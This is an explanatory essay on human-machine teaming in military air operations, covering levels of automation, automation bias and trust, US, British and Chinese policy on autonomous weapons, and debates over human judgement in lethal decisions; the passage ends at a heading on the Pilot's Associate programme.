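# Human-machine teaming in military air operations: doctrine, cognitive decision support and the evidence of benefit

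## The work of an air crew and the ways a machine can share it

Human-machine teaming means arranging work so that people and automated systems each do part of a shared task and adjust to each other. In military aviation the task is usually to find something in the air or on the ground, work out what it is and decide what to do about it, often within minutes or seconds. Autopilots, radars and missile-warning sensors have done parts of this for decades, and air forces now want software to help with judging and deciding too. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes teaming from plain human-machine interaction by its closer collaboration towards a shared objective. But the survey defines ten overlapping terms, so with any particular system it is more useful to ask who does which task than which term applies.

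### One engagement, task by task

The US military commonly divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The sequence is nicknamed the "kill chain", although The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference page, applies it equally to non-lethal work such as airdrops. It is part of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting* publication covers deliberate targeting, which staffs plan in advance, in a separate chapter.

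A fight between aircraft can be described in five steps: detect, identify, decide, shoot and assess. When two fighters patrol with a radar aircraft some way behind them, the radar aircraft often detects a contact first because its larger antenna gives it a longer range. A battle manager on board, an officer who directs aircraft, sensors and weapons during the operation, gives the fighters the contact's bearing, range, height and heading, and the pilots point their own radars at it. Identification usually requires combining several clues: whether the contact answers a coded electronic query, where it took off, what its radar emissions look like, and whether it is keeping to a known air route.

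Several people then share the decision to attack. The rules of engagement, and often the battle manager or a more senior commander, determine whether anyone may attack the contact. The flight leader decides who shoots, from what range and on what path, and assigns targets to the wingman, who searches another part of the sky and guards the leader. After the shot, the pilots and the battle manager check whether the contact is gone and decide whether to attack again. Throughout, the pilots also fly, watch their fuel and listen to the radio. Air forces plan to give part of the wingman's job to collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that take direction from a pilot in a crewed fighter.

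The split between pilot and battle manager fits an old rule. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) held in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* that the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information originates. Pilots should make on-the-spot flying decisions because they know their own fuel and icing, while controllers should plan and coordinate because they see traffic over a wide area. The rule is harder to apply when a data link can give everyone the same picture.

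### The decision loop

Pilots also describe this work as a cycle. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter instructor, developed the observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, in briefings from the 1970s onwards. The pilot observes by taking in data from eyes, radar and radio, and orients by making sense of the data using training, experience and expectation. The pilot then decides on an action, carries it out and observes the result, which starts the next cycle.

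Boyd argued that a pilot who completes the cycle sooner than an opponent changes the situation before the opponent has finished responding, so the opponent keeps acting on outdated information. Much of the military interest in decision software rests on this idea. But Boyd considered orientation the most important step, and acting faster does not help a crew that has mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

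Speeding up one step does not necessarily speed up the whole loop. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and flight decks, cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer aid. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### From a list of strengths to a scale for each function

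Function allocation is the problem of deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The best-known answer to it is in a 1951 report that Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote for the American board planning future air traffic control. In their comparison, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once.

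As Fitts and colleagues warned, nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Software now recognises images and generalises from examples, so pattern perception and inductive reasoning can no longer be safely listed as human strengths. Bainbridge objected that giving each task to whichever party does it better ignores how the two fit together, and how the person stays skilled and motivated enough to do the remaining tasks. Updating the list would not answer that objection. In practice, Bainbridge argued, designers automate what they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks. Automating the easy tasks can make the hard ones harder, because the easy ones kept the operator practised and informed.

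*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which dealt with remotely controlled underwater vehicles, replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale of ten levels of automation. The right-hand column of the table below adds the terms more common in military writing, such as the US Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on artificial intelligence.

| Level | What the machine does | The person's position |
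|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts unaided | No automation |
| 2 | Lists the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Out of the loop |
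| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | Out of the loop |

A person in the loop approves each machine proposal or picks from the options the machine offers. A person on the loop can veto an action that otherwise goes ahead. A person out of the loop cannot intervene. Some writers would say that an operator who can switch the whole system off is still on the loop at level 7. For weapons, it seems better to use the stricter test of whether the person can stop a particular shot before it happens.

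Time to respond matters here as much as formal authority. Fitts and colleagues cite flight tests in which experimenters blindfolded pilots and disoriented them, then let them see their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground instead. With a two-second veto period, such a pilot would formally be on the loop but would have almost no time to think.

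The ten levels describe choosing and acting in detail but barely cover sensing and interpreting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. These correspond roughly to Boyd's observe, orient, decide and act. In their view, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer should judge a proposed setting first by its effect on the person, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

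The missile-warning system that many military transports and helicopters carry shows how the model works. Sensors scan around the aircraft for the ultraviolet or infrared light of a rocket motor without any input from the crew, so information acquisition is near the top of the scale. Analysis is too, since a processor distinguishes an approaching missile from sun glint and gunfire and works out its direction. The level for decision and action depends on a switch. In automatic mode the system selects a pattern of decoy flares, releases them and alerts the crew, which is level 7. In semi-automatic mode it selects the pattern but releases the flares only when someone presses a button, which is level 5. In manual mode the crew choose and release the flares themselves. The pilot flies the evasive turn in all three modes.

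The automatic setting is reasonable because a missile flying at 600 metres a second covers about 930 metres in the 1.55 seconds that those disoriented pilots needed to begin a movement, and a false alarm wastes only a few flares. Using the same settings for a weapon would be much harder to justify, because a false alarm could kill a friendly crew.

### Awareness, workload and trust

The person's share of the work always depends on knowing what is going on, which researchers call situation awareness. Most of them use the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which has three layers: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot may perceive a contact 60 kilometres away, understand that it is heading for a refuelling tanker, and project that it will be within missile range of the tanker in three minutes. Software can supply any of these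 layers, but a pilot who receives only the projection has little to check it against.

Workload is how much a task demands of a person compared with what the person has to give. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and own performance (where a high number means a poor one). The person then goes through all fifteen possible pairs of the six and says which of each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins is its weight, w, from 0 to 5, and with r as its rating the overall score is

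workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Suppose a battle manager rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 20, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted score is 970 divided by 15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, which gives 50, so scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. Both versions record how hard the work seemed to the person afterwards, which may differ from how close they came to missing something. A low score is not always a good sign, because a bored operator can also produce one.

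Trust in a system is calibrated when a crew relies on it only as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. An accuracy figure alone is a poor guide to that reliability, which also depends on how rare the target is. Suppose identification software flags 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5% of friendly and civilian ones. If 100 of 10,000 contacts are hostile, the software correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in six is right. A crew that treats each flag as 95% certain trusts the software far too much, but ignoring the flags would mean losing useful information.

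Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss an event because the machine raised no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of them. Time pressure plausibly makes both errors more likely because checking takes time, which is a difficulty for software meant to speed up decisions.

### Why a person left to watch loses readiness to act

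Fitts and colleagues thought that having a person watch while a machine works was one of the worst arrangements for keeping anyone alert. "Men, on the whole, are poor monitors", they wrote, and they proposed that machines should monitor people instead, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of airspace. The foreword to their report says to expect disagreement on this point, and the psychologists themselves called for tests of it in workplaces such as power plants and military lookout posts.

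Bainbridge set out the mechanisms three decades later. One is that attention lapses. Mackworth's laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Skill also fades, because fine control depends on practice. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now be inexpert, yet has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Operators may also lose track of the current state of the process, or never learn it. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this.

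If designers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, faster and more accurately, the person monitoring it cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings.

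These findings may apply only partly to air combat, because Bainbridge drew mainly on process plants and the half-hour limit on attention comes from watching for rare signals. A fighter pilot has plenty to attend to during an engagement, so the attention problem applies better to a long patrol, a missile battery on alert or a quiet shift at a battle-management console. Loss of skill and the lack of a current picture of the situation are more general problems, and could affect a pilot who has handed most of the flying or targeting to software.

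The remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. When operators have several minutes to respond, Bainbridge suggested regular periods of hands-on control, or simulator practice if that is impractical, though she cautioned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she advised a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the process. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

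### Measures of benefit, and what to compare

Claims that a system helps its crew can rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Measure | What researchers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Seconds from a problem's appearance to a chosen action | A fast wrong decision scores well |
| Plan quality | Grades for each course of action, or the share that break a rule | Depends on the graders and their rules |
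| Workload and awareness | NASA-TLX scores; answers to questions during a paused simulation | Can improve while results stay the same |
| Engagement results | Targets hit, own losses, friendly aircraft hit | Simulated opponents may not fight like real ones |
| Aircraft and lives saved | Losses that the system prevented | Requires a judgement of what would otherwise have happened |

Experiments tend to report the measures at the top of the table because those lower down, though closer to what an air force cares about, are slower and harder to collect. Aerospace America, for example, reported a sevenfold cut in average decision time when US Air Force battle managers worked with AI tools in a June 2025 experiment. A cut from 70 seconds to 10 would be sevenfold and save a minute. Whether that minute matters depends on the quality of the decisions and on how long the rest of the engagement takes.

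The choice of comparison matters as much as the measure. A contest between machine and human shows which is better at the task as the organisers set it up, but not whether a pilot does better with the machine than without it. Testing that requires comparing the team with a pilot working alone, with the same information and time available to both. Even this comparison can overstate the value of teaming. If people score 60 on a planning task, software scores 80 and the two together score 70, the team beats the person by ten points but scores ten points below the software alone.

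In a laboratory experiment, Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, varied how people and a computer shared a dynamic control task. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the computer took over selecting among the options, workload fell and situation awareness rose, but performance improved only slightly. An evaluator who measured only workload would therefore have overestimated the benefit.

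The study used one simulated task, so its two results may not hold in a cockpit. This limitation is common in the field. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most took place in laboratories, where nobody can count aircraft or lives saved.

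## The US Air Force's 2025 doctrine note and rival ways to divide the work

The levels of automation describe how a crew and its software could divide a task, but not which division an air force should choose. Air forces make that choice partly in doctrine, the guidance that tells commanders and staffs how the service expects to fight. The main American doctrinal text on AI is *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which the U.S. Air Force issued on 8 April 2025. It is authoritative but not directive, so commanders should normally follow it but may depart from it when they judge that the situation requires something else.

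### How much error a task can tolerate

The note assigns intuition and reasoning to people and data processing to machines, a division that resembles the list Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. Bainbridge's objection to such lists applies here, because knowing that an officer has good intuition does not show how the officer should check a conclusion that software drew from thousands of radar tracks.

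The note is more helpful on how to set the human share of a particular task, advising that tasks that can tolerate less error need more human judgement. In an inset, the Air Force explains the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", but it expressly does not endorse them as policy. That caution seems right, because a person's position in the loop is a poor measure of the judgement they exercise, since an officer who approves forty proposals in a row without reading them is still in the loop.

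One way to apply the rule is to compare the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that a machine's flag is correct, F the harm from acting on a false flag and M the harm from ignoring a true one. Acting on the flag does less harm on average than ignoring it when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + M).

A reconnaissance drone might carry software that flags possible missile launchers and turns a camera towards them. A false flag wastes a minute of camera time. If overlooking a real launcher would be twenty times as bad, the software should turn the camera whenever a flag has more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being right. Flags from the identification software in the earlier example were right about one time in six, well above that threshold. Asking a person to approve each camera movement would mostly add delay.

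Suppose the flags mark hostile aircraft and the action is to launch a missile. If killing a friendly crew is ten times as bad as letting a hostile aircraft through, the required certainty is 10/11, or about 91%, and a flag that is right one time in six is far below that. Having a person check the flags helps, though perhaps less than expected. A checker who rejects 90% of the false flags and accepts 95% of the true ones raises the share of correct flags to about 65%. A second, equally good checker raises it to about 95%, which is enough, but with both checkers 14 of the 100 hostile aircraft get through, compared with 5 when there are no checkers.

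These weights are invented, and commanders would disagree about the real ones, but the exercise shows that the rule's use of "error" is too broad. The word covers both false alarms and misses, and a task may tolerate one but not the other. An air base under drone attack can waste some ammunition to avoid missing a drone, while a missile battery beside a friendly flight path must avoid false alarms, even if it misses some targets. The second check also worked only because the calculation treated it as independent of the first. Two officers who have learned to trust the same display will tend to make the same mistakes.

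One way to keep the human check independent is to use software only for problems that people already understand well. Major General Luke Cropsey, whose office oversaw roughly fifty command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that in narrow uses operators still have a "fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like, so they can second-guess the machine. But air forces most want AI for problems that people cannot work through in time.

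The rule fits office work better. According to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026), the service is experimenting with AI that prepares promotion and award packages, while people still decide who receives the promotions and awards. A selection board has time to catch a mistake. Defense Daily's *Human Judgment Is the Artificial Intelligence Edge* argues that a commander in an operation may have only minutes, and may lack the context to spot an error before it shapes a serious decision.

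### What binding US policy requires

American forces must comply with the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whereas the doctrine note is only advisory. The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in an annotated copy that this wording has not changed since the 2012 version and has long been central to the US position in United Nations talks.

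The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, subject to conditions. It defines them as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the common belief that the policy requires a person in the loop is a myth. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the department for missing a chance to make "appropriate" less ambiguous. American officials defend the word as deliberately flexible, because a missile-defence gun and a long-range strike weapon need different kinds of supervision. Both points seem fair. A single fixed level of supervision would suit few weapons, but a commander cannot easily tell from the word alone whether a particular arrangement breaches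 the directive.

The procedural rules are more definite. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or intended environment requires a new review.

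Some weapons are exempt from this senior review. The most relevant exemption covers operator-supervised weapons used for local defence of crewed bases, ships or aircraft against very fast or very numerous attacks. The targets must be materiel, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles.

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be tested realistically against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request input from the operator. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. People therefore exercise much of their judgement before the fight, when they decide where, when and against what the weapon may operate.

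The directive may not cover software that only advises. It applies only to weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets to a battle manager is arguably not one, even if the battle manager accepts every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, would close this gap by treating the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

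A revision may already have replaced parts of the 2023 text. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote in July that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan favoured updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

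Critics worried more about who could change the rules. The Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes one who warned that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. The memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who would provide it. Senator Ruben Gallego argued that the update would increase the risk to civilians. A statute would be harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill, approved in committee on 10 June, that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. But as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes, the bill does not say what human judgement would involve, so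 the term would remain unclear even if the bill became law.

### British and Chinese approaches

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, in May 2018, almost seven years before the American doctrine note. Its central argument is that rivals will have access to much the same technology, so the advantage will go to whoever combines people and machines best. A concept note explores how forces might fight in future and is less prescriptive than doctrine.

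The ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, deals with weapons more directly. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide that involvement by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, which leaves room for something close to the American position. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) acknowledges significant risks but calls the growing use of human-machine teams in decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable" because data now arrives faster than people can process it. "Desirable" is the claim that most needs evidence, and the speed of data does not provide it, because people who cannot process the data may also be unable to check what the machine made of it.

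Chinese military writers describe a progression from mechanised to "informatized" and then "intelligentized" war, in which AI has a part in most functions, including command. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Elsa Kania's study of Chinese military writing, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found that some authors expected combat to become too fast for human cognition, which is close to the American argument about speed. Professional military writing records debate among officers, so it does not establish what Chinese units would let a machine do.

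China's diplomatic papers are easier to compare with Western policy. In a 2018 position paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it, including the absence of human control throughout a task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it had started. In a 2022 paper, China distinguished such "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. The unacceptable category is so narrow that almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside it, including one that operators could not in practice stop before a particular shot.

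| Text | Status | The person's part in using force |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Air Force doctrine note, 2025 | Advice to commanders | More judgement where a task tolerates less error |
| Department of Defense directive, 2023 | Binding policy, with an update ordered in June 2026 | "Appropriate levels" of judgement, with no fixed place in the loop |
| British policy paper, 2022 | Government policy | Involvement that suits the context, in real time or through limits set beforehand |
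| Chinese papers, 2018 and 2022 | Negotiating positions | Ability to suspend the weapon |

No international rule resolves these differences. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes sharp divisions among delegations at the session of government experts that ended in Geneva on 6 March 2026.

### The argument from speed

The doctrine note leaves commanders to decide how much judgement a task needs. First Lieutenant Ian Palmer, an electronic warfare officer, wanted doctrine to give them an explicit mechanism for deciding. In *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, which won a 2024 Air Force doctrine essay contest, he argues that adding AI tools to existing procedures will speed up operations only to a point, because as long as people make the decisions, the time they take will limit the pace of the observe-orient-decide-act loop.

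Palmer's example is defence against drones. A radar centre detects a suspicious aircraft and passes the track to the air operations centre. Before anyone shoots, someone with identification authority must declare the contact hostile, someone with commit authority must send an aircraft or other weapon against it, and someone with engagement authority must permit the attack. This works for one drone, but an adversary who sends many, in different parts of the theatre, forces the same few people to run several of these sequences at once. Commanders can divide the area into regions and sectors, but existing doctrine gives sector commanders no way to delegate their authority further, and doing so would only move the overload to the next person down.

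In a hypothetical attack, 40 drones arrive over ten minutes and a commander needs 30 seconds to approve each engagement. Approving them all would take twenty minutes, so half the drones would go unanswered. Palmer would let the commander put engagement authority on the loop, meaning that the machine would engage drones by itself while the commander watched and vetoed mistakes. The commander could announce the change in the theatre's written special instructions before an attack, or by voice during one.

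The choice would depend on the number and type of threats, the software's ability and the political situation. Palmer would keep people in the loop for high-value targets, strategic attack and covert operations, and would want closer human oversight wherever the rules of engagement are restrictive. People would remain responsible for the results in every mode. The proposal is more careful than removing people, and its advantage over a blanket order to shoot every drone is that the commander can still intervene.

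Even so, the veto is weakest in the case for which Palmer recommends it. In the example above, the commander has an average of 15 seconds to judge each engagement. If the same 40 drones arrive in two minutes, the average falls to three seconds, and the commander is only nominally on the loop. Software might help by flagging doubtful cases, but the commander would then depend on the machine to detect its own mistakes.

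Palmer also assumes that human decisions are always the limiting factor, but gives no timings. A fighter that has to fly 100 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour takes 400 seconds to arrive, so eliminating a one-minute decision would shorten the total response from 460 seconds to 400, or by 13%. A drone two kilometres from a base and approaching at 50 metres a second arrives in 40 seconds, so a one-minute decision would come too late. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, battle managers reportedly made decisions faster with AI help, but the value of the time saved also depends on travel times like these.

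The case for a smaller human role is therefore strongest in close-in defence, where existing policy largely accepts it. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for supervised local defence covers fast and numerous attacks. It less clearly covers a machine with engagement authority across a whole theatre, where friendly and civilian aircraft are also flying.

Palmer supports the value of teaming with a 2005 online chess tournament in which people and computers could collaborate in any way they liked. The winners were average players with average computers and a better method of working together, and they beat grandmasters who had stronger computers. The result shows that procedure matters, but chess players see the whole board and know the rules their opponent must follow. Chess programs have also since improved so much that a human partner adds little, which an air force could read as an argument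 for leaving people out altogether. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said as much about flying in July 2026 when he said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*).

### The argument for keeping lethal decisions with people

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand expressed the opposing view in moral terms, telling NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." The military version of the argument depends more on restraint than on whether software could have a conscience. Using force well often means holding back, and the data may not include the reasons to do so.

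Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a targeting system that might capably and reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons onto them without taking account of civilians nearby. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a high hit rate would not make the system fit to choose its own targets. A more restrained system could look less reliable on a test that counted only strikes. Designers could add estimates of civilian harm to the software, but they would still have to anticipate what matters, and Palmer accepts that machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected ways when conditions differ from their training data.

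People get these decisions wrong too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins its case for human judgement with a US Army Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Exhaustion, darkness and fear are conditions in which a machine might do better. The argument therefore succeeds only if people can exercise judgement at the point where the system requires it, with the time and information available then.

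The lapses of attention and loss of skill that Bainbridge described are a further difficulty. *From Reliability to Fit*, an analysis from the US Army War College's press, warns that as AI improves, it can become too fast and complex for operators to control effectively. Requiring a person's approval could then preserve the appearance of human judgement but little of its substance. A commander also cannot simply learn from results which recommendations to accept, because the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

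Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, responds to this by proposing to assess the person and the system together, based on whether the system makes the battlespace more intelligible, whether it supports sound reasoning under uncertainty, and whether decisions improve through feedback. The monograph's foreword concludes that an advantage will not come from "replacing military judgment with faster computation". That is plausible for planning an operation, where a better-informed decision can be worth an extra hour, but it does not help the base commander who has 40 seconds to decide.

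The two positions are easier to reconcile if human judgement can come before the moment of firing. A commander could spend an hour deciding that a gun may fire automatically only at small, slow objects, within three kilometres of the base, until dawn, and with all friendly drones grounded. This would involve more judgement than 40 hurried approvals. The approach works less well when the situation changes during the night, for example because a medical helicopter needs to land, since somebody then has to remember to change the settings.

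### People as handlers

Whether people approve, supervise or set limits, they need some basis for trusting a system whose workings they cannot follow. Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the usual words for the human role are part of the problem, because "user" and "deployer" suggest a simple tool that does what its owner makes it do. Wood proposes that people instead regard themselves as handlers, like soldiers who handle military dogs.

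The proposal is partly a criticism of the "centaur", a popular military image of human-machine teaming based on the mythical creature that is half man and half horse. Because a centaur is a single being, the image makes it easy to overlook that an autonomous system may do something its operator neither directed nor wanted. A dog handler, by contrast, expects the dog to act independently, trains it, learns its limits and decides when to let it off the leash. If the dog attacks the wrong person, a human is still responsible, even though the dog made the choice.

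Wood does not reject teaming altogether, and ends the paper hoping that people will come to treat these systems as collaborators, with the handler relationship as a starting point. The two ideas are in some tension, because a collaborator normally shares responsibility for a decision, while much of the handler model's appeal is that responsibility stays with the person.

The argument relies on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that everyday ideas of trust fall into four groups. Two concern performance (whether something is capable and reliable) and two are moral (whether it is sincere and ethical). A system can do well on one and badly on another, and the mission affects which ones matter. Wood notes that an infantry unit at war might trust a lethal drone that peacekeepers would find useless and untrustworthy.

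In Wood's view, none of this requires the system to be transparent. People trust one another without knowing exactly what others are thinking, and pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, despite understanding their behavior less. Through familiarity, handlers learn to sense when something is wrong, as experienced pilots do with their aircraft. Software that explains its outputs may help, but a crew must also trust the explanations, and a misleading explanation could damage trust more than having none.

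This conflicts with Directive 3000.09, which requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. The directive's position is stronger at least for investigating mistaken attacks, because investigators need to know what happened and a handler's feel for the system is of little use to them. Wood acknowledges that such investigations matter and does not oppose transparency where engineers can achieve it.

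The analogy has other limits. A software update can alter a system's behaviour overnight and make part of a crew's experience out of date, whereas a dog's character does not change that quickly. A software fault may also affect every aircraft running the same code, while a dog's bad habit affects only one team. Familiarity can also create misplaced confidence. Wood concedes that pet owners who trust their animals cannot always predict what they will do, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary.

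Wood suggests that trust in an opaque system's reliability can grow as it passes more tests. But that trust grows slowly. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. After 300 perfect trials the true rate could still be about 1%, and it would take 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1%. These figures hold only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

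Still, the handler model has a practical implication that the other positions tend to neglect. If safe use depends on familiarity, crews need many hours with the particular system they will take to war, including hours in which it fails. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall similarly recommended simulations and exercises as the key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft.

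### The doctrine, training and permissions still missing

In 2026 Air Force leaders were setting goals that their doctrine and training did not yet support. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), a February article by a staff sergeant, quoted Pete Hegseth's promise of an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains". Cropsey, by then a lieutenant general, described the five-year vision as "high trust human machine teams" on an Air & Space Forces Association (AFA) panel, transcribed as *AI Autonomy in the Fight*. On the same panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich said he expected crewed and uncrewed aircraft to work together at scale within five years, in large exercises and in operations.

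By September, Tucker (2026) had reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would require new doctrine, training and permissions. The 2025 note covers only part of that doctrine. It includes a rule about error, but it lacks Palmer's mechanism for a commander to change the division of work during an operation and tell everyone else.

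Training is further along, at least at a basic level, since the Air Force launched an AI course for all airmen in the spring. In August, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) covered a RAND report that recommended treating AI skills as part of readiness for war and building them over a career through certificates that add to one another. General courses of this kind would teach airmen what AI can do, but would not give them the familiarity with one particular system that Wood's handlers need.

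Permissions are the most contentious part. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, argued that people should begin in the loop and eventually move outside it, because drones arrive in large numbers and leave a battle captain only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *'It's not science fiction'*). The panellists conceded that trust is hard to build while the industry is still working out its own AI policies. Epirus sells weapons for this task, so it has an interest in the answer, but his point about response time is sound for close-in defence. The proposal lacks a test for when people should move outside the loop, which would need to specify how many engagements are required, under what conditions and with how many errors.

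*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* proposes a tool that could form part of such a test for collaborative combat aircraft. The tool would rate the data behind an aircraft's software against set criteria and show the commander how much risk a mission would involve. A commander who saw that the software had little data on a new enemy radar could keep that aircraft under closer control or send it somewhere else. The ratings would be only as good as the criteria, and commanders could accept a single score as uncritically as any other machine output. But the tool would at least give the person who grants permission some information to use besides confidence in the system.

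## Pilot's Associate and what a cognitive combat management system contains

"Cognitive combat management system" is a general term, not a product name, for a whole system that assesses the fight, plans, and shares tasks with a crew according to their intent and workload. A pilot can grant permissions more easily if the system has distinct parts, and might let it manage the fuel but not choose a target. According to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (Cox, 2009), the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran an early program to build such a system, called Pilot's Associate, from 1986 to 1992.

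Pilot's Associate addressed the problem of pilots having too much information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (1984) quoted Brigadier General Ronald Yates, then the F-16 programme manager, as saying of the fighter pilot of the day, "Often, he doesn't know what to do first." Yates thought pilots needed something to point out their targets and the threat most likely to kill them, rather than more sensors or switches.

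### The five parts of Pilot's Associate

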